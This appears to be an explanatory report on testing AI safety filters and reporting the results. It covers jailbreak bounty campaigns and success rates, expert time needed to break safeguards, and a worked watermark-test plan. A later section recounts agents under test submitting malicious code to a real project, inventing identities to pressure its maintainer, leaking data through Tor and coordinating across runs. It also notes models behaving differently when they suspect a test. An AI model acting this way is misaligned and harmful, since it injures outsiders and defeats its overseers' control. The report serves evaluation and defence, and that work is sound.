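Testing a model's trained refusals and its classifier separately does not show how many attacks get past both. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent get through when their failures are unrelated, but 10 per cent get through when both miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains its refusals for biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of the whole system can show whether that worked.

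Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer of safeguards at Anthropic reduced successful attacks. They tested different combinations of filters on a sample of prompts that testers had written to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with trained refusals. Adding a classifier on the user's input cut this to 2 per cent, and adding another on the model's output cut it to 0.5 per cent. Most of the reduction came from the input classifier, but other prompts could give a different split, because the testers had written these ones to get past classifiers.

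Failures can also arise in the connections between layers. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the service, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair in a study of classifiers. But the deployed system still failed, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed the problem.

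Account monitoring depends on what a user does over time, so a single prompt can't test it. Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* rewards outsiders for finding universal jailbreaks, and is also meant to test whether the company's monitoring detects them.

### Stating what the filters must prevent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

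1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have third parties gather some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since people will develop new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to.

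The first step is easy to skip, but results are hard to compare without it. Sharma and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it reliably extracts detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a field. OpenAI's first-pass criterion for the private firms that tested GPT-5.6 was prohibited output on multiple examples. Counts based on these two definitions would not meet Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for comparison. For the last step, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers an example safety case, a structured argument that links test results to a release decision.

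### Fixed prompt sets

The least expensive test is a fixed set of prompts that a developer runs on every new version. It works well for noticing that a model has become worse at something, or for comparing versions on known attacks, but the score depends heavily on where the prompts came from. With its trained refusals alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to block 14 per cent of the attacks in the sample from human testers and 86 per cent of those in a synthetic set that Anthropic built later. The two tests used different versions of the model and different scoring rules. The choice of prompts probably contributed to the gap too, because Anthropic had removed synthetic prompts that failed against a model without safety training. Adding the classifiers cut the attack success rate on the synthetic set to 4.4 per cent.

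The choice of test prompts also affects comparisons between old and new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak set came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly on them. If the 91.5 per cent comes from that set, some of the improvement reflects the choice of prompts. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model had not simply learned to refuse that attacker's style.

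The fixed set also tests trained refusals alone, without the classifiers and monitors in the live product. It can't show how many of Astra's responses to the attacks it failed to refuse would have reached a user.

### Five campaigns

People who invent their own attacks provide a different kind of evidence, and their working conditions vary widely. Sharma and colleagues report on a bounty in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of a public demo that followed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the next generation. The GPT-5.6 card covers two more campaigns, one by private firms and one by AISI.

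| Campaign | Testers and effort | Access | Criterion | Result | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty, reported January 2025 | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | Description of the filters, feedback on reports | One jailbreak answers all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | None of 113 reports succeeded | About 44% of all Claude.ai traffic refused |
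| Anthropic demo, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Automatic grading of answers | One jailbreak gives detailed answers to all eight questions | One universal jailbreak, one borderline | No figure for the demo |
| Anthropic's newer classifiers, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | Prompts to the guarded model | All eight answers comparable in detail to an unguarded model's | None succeeded | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
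| GPT-5.6, private firms, from June 2026 | Four firms, over a month | Monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | Prohibited output on multiple examples | OpenAI says it mitigated all findings before launch | 1.1% of benign biology prompts, trained refusals only |
| GPT-5.6, AISI, 2026 | Several rounds | Monitor's reasoning, live labels, exact policy wording | Universal jailbreak | Found in every round, for cybersecurity | As above |

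### What a bounty can find

A bounty brings in many people with different ideas. Anthropic's bounty drew academics, professional testers and motivated newcomers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. But few of them could work on it for long. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours for each active tester. They could easily have missed an attack that takes one person 100 hours of sustained work. Sharma and colleagues also note that testers had less reason to look for stronger attacks because payment began once answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's.

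A finding of "no universal jailbreak" does not rule out partial ones. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

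Anthropic justifies its choice by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. If someone needs detailed answers to ten questions and has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 per cent. OpenAI reasons similarly about cyberattacks, which take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. The argument is sound for people who depend on one model for everything, but much weaker for an expert who is missing one step or someone who can get the other answers from a less protected model.

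In the public demo, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did on the sixth and seventh. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The company points out that the demo was easier than real misuse because participants could check each answer with an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out, and because Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged all week instead of responding to attacks. Both points are fair, but a real product has to withstand attacks for much longer than a week.

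### Anthropic's newer classifiers

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* reports that in May 2025 the company moved its testers to a new bounty covering the classifiers for Claude Opus 4. Later work by Cunningham and colleagues compares several classifier designs. The older design judged the user's input and the model's output separately, while the newer one, an exchange classifier, judges the output together with the input that led to it. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

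Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one. The rate per query fell by a little over half, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally strong and each query were independent, the newer one would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. Testers found five more vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to a cheaper two-stage version of the newer design. Including those results lowers the probability to about 8 per cent. The newer design is probably better, but the evidence for a twofold improvement is weak.

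No bounty participant found a single jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Someone relying on the bounty result alone would therefore have overestimated how well the filter resists jailbreaks.

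The final version combines classifiers of this kind with others that use signals inside the model. Cunningham and colleagues rate it as the most robust system they tested. Testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, but that alone is weak support for the rating. In the 2025 demo, testers found one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours of testing would produce none about 63 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions, testers and criteria differed.

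### Two accounts of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports on page 77 that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to then, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The card's introduction does not mention these findings. In it, OpenAI calls the safeguards "our most robust yet", describes more intensive testing than for any earlier release, and says it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them.

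Both statements can be true because OpenAI's claim compares GPT-5.6 with earlier OpenAI models, while AISI's finding concerns whether skilled people could still break it. The introduction describes how hard people tried to break the system but doesn't mention that one group succeeded every time.

AISI could also see the monitor's reasoning and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers lack this help, so they would probably need longer to find jailbreaks. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The only AISI jailbreaks mentioned in the card concern cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether AISI also tested the biological safeguards.

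The private firms had similar access, and OpenAI had worked with them on earlier launches. Long experience with one company's filters helps a firm find weak points quickly and get them repaired. The public learns much less from this work, because OpenAI reports that it mitigated everything the firms found but does not say how many universal jailbreaks there were or how long each took to find.

A government institute such as AISI does not sell the models it tests, and it can test several companies' systems in the same way. But it depends on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Its published comparisons show how much safeguards vary, but they do not name the models, so customers cannot use them to choose between products. For GPT-5.6, readers learned of the outside tester's findings through the developer's own card.

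### Why testers have to adapt

Developers fix the failures they know about, so old attacks become less informative as tests. OpenAI, for example, used over 700,000 hours of GPU time in an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tried its best attack on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of tasks under the attack, compared with 83.6 per cent normally. With blocking on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks, but on none after OpenAI added further protections.

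The zero shows that the repair worked against that attack. AISI went through the same cycle of attack and repair but used a new attack each time, and it succeeded in every round. If it had only repeated its earlier attacks, the safeguards might have seemed to improve until they were perfect.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that change strategy during a conversation based on the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. This test is harder than a fixed set of prompts, but the attackers came from OpenAI's own exercises and, again, tested only the model's trained refusals. Outside attackers are also automating their methods. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

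Testers also need to check how useful the answers are after a successful attack, because some attacks make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of a kind that could evade the older classifiers to Claude Opus 4 and tested it on difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under the other. The researchers warned that new attacks could reduce the model's abilities less, and the jailbreaks AISI later found for GPT-5.6 did not appear to reduce its performance on public cybersecurity benchmarks.

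### Expert time as a measure of strength

AISI measures how long testers take to break a system's safeguards, since those who keep trying usually succeed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse in the first and over seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long.

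This is good evidence that the second system was harder to break, but each system was measured only once. The first took 10 minutes because a suitable jailbreak was already public, while the second required a new one. Expert time therefore measures how long it takes to discover an attack, which the next person may be able to copy in minutes. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack. How long a filter lasts in practice depends partly on whether the discoverer publishes the attack and how quickly the developer responds.

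The improvement was also uneven. Getting past the same system's safeguards could take much longer for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because a user can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off the other filters. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences.

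Hours from different campaigns are hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues report an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks for the older classifiers, and 100 hours for the only one found for the first exchange classifier. Testers reported these hours themselves, and the figures exclude people who tried and failed. A bounty's headline figure, by contrast, is the total time spent by all participants, so 3,700 hours shared among 339 people is not directly comparable with seven hours of one expert's time.

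### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A filter that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test. Nobody fully defeated the classifiers in Anthropic's first bounty, but they also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released them in that form. The next version, built to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The 2026 version flags 0.05 per cent of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of the flagged exchanges may be harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower.

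An average over all traffic does not show which users the filters affect most. Most people never ask about toxins or viruses, but a chemist or biologist may do so every day. If such questions made up 1 per cent of traffic and attracted all the flags, the newer classifiers would flag 5 per cent of them. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

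OpenAI's biology figures show a trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and answering dangerous ones. GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3 per cent of harmless prompts about advanced biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 1.1 per cent. However, the share of unsafe answers to the most dangerous prompts rose from 4.2 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 5.7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only trained refusals. OpenAI reports that its additional monitor caught 94.8 per cent of the biology examples and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test set, but gives no corresponding false-alarm rate.

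In cybersecurity, OpenAI chose to accept more refusals of legitimate requests. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. With Astra, it warned that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear to be about security. Vetted researchers can apply for versions with fewer restrictions, but this helps established organisations more than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software.

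GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, together with false positive rates on harmless prompts. Customers could then see whether a filter that stops more attacks does so by recognising them better or by refusing more requests of every kind.

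## Planning a test under realistic conditions

A tester can avoid many of the problems that made the safety-filter campaigns hard to compare by writing a plan first, in this order:

1. Write the exact claim.
2. State the threat model.
3. List the conditions that each item will go through.
4. Choose items that should trigger the control and items that should not.
5. Fix the decision rule and the sample size.
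6. Run the test without changing the plan.

In an invented example, a picture agency sells photographs and AI-made images. It puts an invisible watermark in the AI images and offers customers a tool that looks for it. The agency claims that its AI images stay recognisable and that the tool wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of genuine photographs.

### The claim and the opponent

The first claim is too vague to test because it omits how often the tool should recognise the images and after what kind of handling. Even the purpose of a watermark can be unclear. Young and colleagues distinguish robust watermarks, which should survive changes to a picture, from fragile ones, which should become invalid after mild changes. Losing the watermark after compression is therefore a failure if it was meant to be robust, but the intended result if it was meant to be fragile.

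The tester and the agency agree on a more exact version: at its normal settings, the public tool detects the watermark in at least 95 per cent of the agency's AI images, both in untouched files and after each of three kinds of ordinary handling.

The second claim includes a number but no definition of a genuine photograph. If a photographer removes a dust spot with an AI tool that adds the agency's watermark, the checking tool would correctly detect the watermark, but a customer might conclude that the whole scene was fake. The tester leaves such pictures out of the 0.1 per cent calculation and studies them separately.

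The threat model for both claims is a careless user who has no special skill, has access only to the public tool and is not trying to hide anything. Stating this stops the agency from presenting a watermark that survives a screenshot as proof of security, and stops critics from calling the claim false because an expert removed the watermark.

### From a clean file to a deliberate attacker

The tester starts with the untouched file, because a tool that misses the watermark there has a problem unrelated to handling. The tester then applies each of the other conditions to a fresh copy of that file, so that their effects don't mix.

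| Condition | What the tester does | Likely source of any new failure |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Checks the file as the agency delivers it | The watermarking process or the checking tool |
| Platform upload and download | Posts the file to one named platform with default settings and downloads the copy that viewers get | The platform's processing |
| Screenshot | Shows the picture at a fixed size on a named device and captures the screen | Resizing and re-encoding |
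| Crop and resave | Keeps the central 80 per cent of each side and saves at a fixed JPEG quality | A common edit |

The exact settings of an edit can affect the result. For example, a crop that keeps 80 per cent of each side leaves 64 per cent of the picture, which is much milder than the crops Reuters used to defeat Meta's detector. Testers can't control a platform's processing, so they record the date, app, device and type of account. They also compare the downloaded file with the original. If the two are identical, the test only repeats the one on untouched images. Two hundred images posted to one platform can give a good estimate for that platform at that time, but not for others.

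Deliberate attacks need a separate test with its own threat model, which specifies the attacker's skill, working hours and number of queries to the checking tool. The tester runs this test on copies, with the agency's permission. It should cover attempts to hide the watermark in AI images and attempts to make the tool flag genuine photographs. An attack counts as successful only if the picture is still usable, which should be judged by people who haven't seen the original.

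Tests of safety filters can follow a similar progression. They can start with ordinary requests, move on to harmless questions about sensitive subjects and then to known attacks, and end with people inventing new attacks.

The plan should also cover people who misread a correct signal, as Young and colleagues recommend. In the example, the tester shows 100 customers a set of pictures with the tool's results and asks whether a camera recorded each scene. Some pictures come from another company's AI model, so the tool correctly reports no agency watermark, and the tester counts how many customers wrongly take this to mean that the scene is real. The set also includes the photograph with the dust spot removed, to see how many customers reject it as fake. With 100 customers, the margin of error on each share is at most about ten percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell a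 common misunderstanding from a rare one.

### Items that should and should not trigger the tool

The tester draws 200 marked images at random from the agency's catalogue, because the agency might pick easy ones if it chose them. Every image goes through all four conditions, so the conditions are directly comparable, but the 800 checks come from only 200 independent images.

The unmarked photographs need a documented origin. Pictures from before the agency sold AI images are the safest choice, but a sample of only old pictures would miss false alarms caused by the processing in newer phones, so the tester also includes recent photographs for which the agency holds the original camera files. The sample has only one picture from each assignment, since frames of the same scene are likely to pass or fail together.

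Night scenes, photographs with plain white backgrounds and heavily edited photographs may be more likely to cause false alarms. The tester puts extra examples of these in a separate set, because adding them to the main sample would make its false positive rate unrepresentative of the agency's archive.

The tester stores a hash of every file and records which computer ran the checks. The computer can affect the results. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some watermark bits changed between two common types of processor, which converted colours differently.

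### The decision rule for marked images

The agency's tool can return "found", "possible" or "not found". Counting "possible" as a detection helps the agency's first claim and hurts its second, so the tester has to use the same rule for both. In this test, the tester counts "possible" as a detection, assuming that most customers would treat it as a warning.

For each condition, the number of misses among the 200 marked images leads to one of three conclusions:

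- up to four misses support the claim that the tool detects at least 95 per cent
- five to 15 leave the question open
- 16 or more contradict the claim

If the true detection rate were exactly 95 per cent, the tool would miss ten images on average. It would have a 2.6 per cent chance of missing four or fewer and a 4.4 per cent chance of missing 16 or more, both below the customary 5 per cent significance level.

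The tester should also check whether a good watermark is likely to pass. The claim covers all four conditions, so the watermark has to pass in each. A watermark with a true detection rate of 99 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of passing in any one condition, but at 98 per cent the chance falls to 63 per cent. An agency that expects a rate of about 98 per cent should therefore ask for a larger sample before the test begins.

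### Why the second claim needs 3,000 photographs

To show that the false positive rate is below the 0.1 per cent the agency claims, the tester also needs about 3,000 unmarked photographs (at least 2,995), none of which the tool flags. With only 200 photographs and no false alarms, the zero-failure formula would put the upper limit on the rate at 1.5 per cent, 15 times the claimed rate.

This test is strict. A tool that wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of photographs meets the agency's claim comfortably, but it would still produce at least one false alarm in 3,000 photographs 78 per cent of the time. The tester can allow for a false alarm or two by using a larger sample:

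| False alarms allowed | Photographs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If the tester plans for 3,000 photographs but extends the sample to 4,750 after getting one false alarm, a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

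With a limited budget, the tester chooses 3,000 untouched photographs and will treat the claim as supported only if there are no false alarms. One to six would leave the claim unresolved, and seven or more would contradict it. The tester also puts 200 of the photographs through the other three conditions to check whether handling causes false alarms. This smaller test can reveal a common problem but can't support a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for processed photographs.

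### Running the test

A short trial with ten spare files shows whether the procedure works and whether the tool can return both positive and negative results. The tester then gives the files random names and mixes the marked and unmarked ones so that the person recording the results doesn't know which is which.

The agency may update its tool partway through the test. To detect this, the tester checks the same few untouched files at the beginning and end of each day. The plan also needs a rule for failed uploads, such as retrying once and then counting the file as untested. If the tester has to change the plan after seeing results, the changed version is a new test and needs fresh files.

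### Permission, privacy and platform rules

The most realistic test may not be acceptable. The agency can permit tests of its own tool, but not tests on a social media platform, which may restrict automated uploads, multiple accounts or unlabeled AI images. Posting 200 pictures by hand over several days may be the only way to stay within the platform's rules.

People who see the posts haven't agreed to take part. A convincing picture of a flood could spread as news, and deleting the post would not remove other people's copies. Rijsbosch and colleagues reduced this risk by posting harmless street scenes from an empty account. The agency's tester could also limit who can see the posts, but the platform might process private posts differently. Posting a few harmless pictures both privately and publicly would help to check whether it does.

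Privacy also affects the choice of photographs, because uploading a picture to an outside checking tool gives a copy to the company that runs it. Kazempourradi and colleagues avoided this by using only public media. They also cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable images from fingerprints made by three methods, including PDQ, so publishing fingerprints instead of the pictures is not always safe.

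### A live test that reached strangers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer networks. It was testing the agents' abilities, not a safety filter, but testers of filters also have to decide how much of the real world to connect to a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters.

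In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

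UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but staff learned of them only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

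The design of the test contributed to the incident. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders or misuse their internet access. In some runs, an error in the task instructions misled the agent into thinking it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. That error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with the correct instructions also acted against outsiders.

The incident also raises a statistical problem because the 122 runs were not independent trials. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

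### Why an instruction is not enough

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulator with no internet access and edited the summary of earlier work given to the model. When 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

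The instruction clearly helped, but with 25 replays, the 95 per cent interval for the remaining rate runs from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often appear in the main instructions, where they might work better. Even so, a tester can't rely on a sentence in a prompt to protect strangers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

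AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could then resume most of its testing. It now requires a specific reason to give a model internet access, and is adding checks that the model can solve the task in the intended way. In the July test, the agents had internet access partly to download tools. Local copies might have met that need without connecting the agents to anyone outside.

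Testers also need to confirm that any barrier works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the cases in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. Testers might have found the error by trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before the first run.

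The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends a threat model for the test itself that covers how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises testers to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

### What a simulation loses

A closed simulation protects outsiders, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of its runs, so its rate could differ on the real internet.

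Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real, because in July Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

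## Recording and reporting what held and what failed

At the end of the picture agency's test, the tester has one line of data for each check, listing the file, the condition applied to it and the result the tool displayed. The report should let a stranger follow how those lines lead to the conclusion, and repeat the test later to see whether the conclusion still holds.

### Four outcomes

The tester sorts every check, for every control and condition, into one of four categories:

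- held: the control gave the right result, such as finding the watermark in a marked image or finding none in a camera photograph
- signal lost: the control should have found something but found nothing
- wrong signal shown: the control reported something false, such as a watermark in an unmarked photograph or another picture's manifest
- not tested: nobody ran the check, or something unrelated to the control stopped it, such as a rejected upload

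When a picture loses its provenance signal, readers are no worse off than with most pictures, which carry no provenance, and they can still look for other evidence. A wrong signal gives them a reason to stop looking, and it can harm someone else, such as a photographer whose real picture gets an AI label. Lowering a watermark detector's threshold recovers lost signals but produces more wrong ones, so a combined failure rate could stay the same while the tool became more harmful.

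For a safety filter, a harmful answer that gets through counts as a lost signal, and a refusal of a harmless request counts as a wrong signal. "Not tested" needs its own category because readers tend to assume an empty cell means a pass.

Testers need rules for classifying some results before the test starts. If a cropped picture keeps its old manifest, the hash no longer matches. The tester records a lost signal if the validator reports the mismatch, and a wrong signal if it displays the manifest as valid. Near-copies are harder to classify. Kazempourradi and colleagues had 54 photographs that were recoloured or re-mounted versions of registered ones. SSCD, a fingerprint trained to find copies, matched them to the registered picture in 139 of 216 searches, and the simpler pHash did so in three. Whether those matches are right depends on whether the service is meant to identify the same artwork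 or the exact file that someone signed.

A detector can read a watermark perfectly and still not identify the source, because two files can carry the same identifier. The audio watermark AudioSeal has only 65,536 possible identifiers. When the same researchers assigned them at random to 200 tracks, two tracks got the same one. The chance of at least one clash was about one in four.

### The agency's results

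The agency also attaches a C2PA manifest to each AI image. It made no claim about how well manifests survive, but the tester checked for them in the same files. These are the invented results:

| Condition | Watermark read | 95% interval | Verdict on the 95% claim | Manifest read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 200 of 200 (100%) | 98–100% | Supported | 200 of 200 |
| Platform upload and download | 188 of 200 (94%) | 90–97% | Open | 0 of 200 |
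| Screenshot | 170 of 200 (85%) | 79–90% | Contradicted | 0 of 200 |
| Crop and resave | 142 of 200 (71%) | 64–77% | Contradicted | 0 of 200 |
| Deliberate attack | Not tested | – | – | Not tested |

Every miss in the table is a lost signal. The tester and the agency set the rule for the verdicts beforehand: 16 or more misses contradict the claim. The agency claimed at least 95 per cent in all four conditions, so the test contradicts its claim as a whole, even though the result for platform uploads is open.

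The intervals are two-sided and exact. For 142 of 200, the limits L and U are the true rates at which a result this high or this low would become unlikely:

- chance of 142 or more if the true rate is L = 2.5 per cent, so L is about 64 per cent
- chance of 142 or fewer if the true rate is U = 2.5 per cent, so U is about 77 per cent

The average, which the agency might prefer to publish, is 87.5 per cent (700 of 800 checks), or 16.5 percentage points above the rate for cropped images. It also depends on which conditions the tester chose. Adding two more in which the tool read the watermark as often as it did with no handling would raise the average to 91.7 per cent without any change to the watermark.

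Even the full table doesn't show how many of the 200 images kept a readable watermark through every condition, which the agency would want to know. The figure could be as low as 50 per cent, if the 12, 30 and 58 misses were all different images, or as high as 71 per cent, if the same images kept failing. The agency can find the actual figure in the file of raw results, and can also check whether the failing images have something in common, such as large areas of plain sky.

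The tool raised no false alarms in 3,000 untouched photographs. The one-sided upper limit on the false positive rate is therefore just under 0.1 per cent, which supports the agency's second claim for untouched photographs. The upper limit of a two-sided interval would be 0.12 per cent, and Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that getting it below 0.1 per cent would take 3,688 independent items without a false alarm.

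The evidence supports the claim that, between 9 and 13 November 2026, version 2.1 of the agency's tool found the watermark in 142 of 200 randomly chosen AI images (71 per cent, 95 per cent interval 64 to 77) after they were cropped to 80 per cent of their width and height and resaved at JPEG quality 75.

The results do not support the claim that "the watermark survives everyday use 87.5 per cent of the time." That claim leaves out the version and date, and treats an average over four chosen conditions as the chance that a typical picture keeps its watermark.

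### What a repeatable report contains

| Contents | Reason |
|---|---|
| The claim, in the words tested | Stops people from applying the result to a broader claim |
| System version and test dates | The vendor may change the system the following week |
| Threat model | A result for careless users can't stand in for one about attackers |
| Tester's access | Someone who can see a detector's internal scores may find failures that the public can't |
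| Items, how the tester chose them, and a hash of each | Lets others confirm that they have the same files |
| Settings, instructions and environment | Small differences in any of these can change the result |
| Decision rule, and when the tester fixed it | A rule chosen afterwards can turn a failure into a pass |
| Judge | Judges can disagree about the same answer |
| Number of attempts on each item | One success in 100 tries means something different from one success in one |
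| Raw outcomes | Lets others apply a different rule or look for patterns |
| Intervals, and the method behind them | Show how far chance could have moved the result |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Dropping difficult items can raise a score |
| Funding and other interests | Readers can look harder at the choices that favour the funder |
| The vendor's reply | The vendor may spot an error or dispute a setting |

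Raw outcomes are easy to neglect because a summary seems enough at the time. Kazempourradi and colleagues had to run their fingerprint tests a second time, partly because they had not kept the score for each search in the first run and needed those scores to calculate proper intervals. In the agency's test, a reader with the raw outcomes could check the decision to count "possible" as a detection. If 20 of the 142 detections after cropping were only "possible", a reader who excluded them would count 122, or 61 per cent.

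Exclusions can change a score greatly, as with the near-copies in the shop catalogue. In the same benchmark, Chromaprint, a widely used audio fingerprint, detected 36.4 per cent of altered copies before the researchers dealt with duplicate recordings and 70.4 per cent afterwards.

Settings include the format of the questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of laboratory problem-solving in which OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer. When the test's developer later required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI stated the format in its report but did not explain that the easier format could hide a difference between the models.

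A red-team report also needs to include the exact instructions that the attackers received. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) tested automated attackers and found that changing their instructions changed both the attacks they produced and the kinds of harm they uncovered. A team told to look for dangerous medical advice may find a lot of it but no privacy leaks, and a reader who doesn't know the instructions could conclude that the system protects privacy well. The paper prints its five instruction templates in full and names every model it used.

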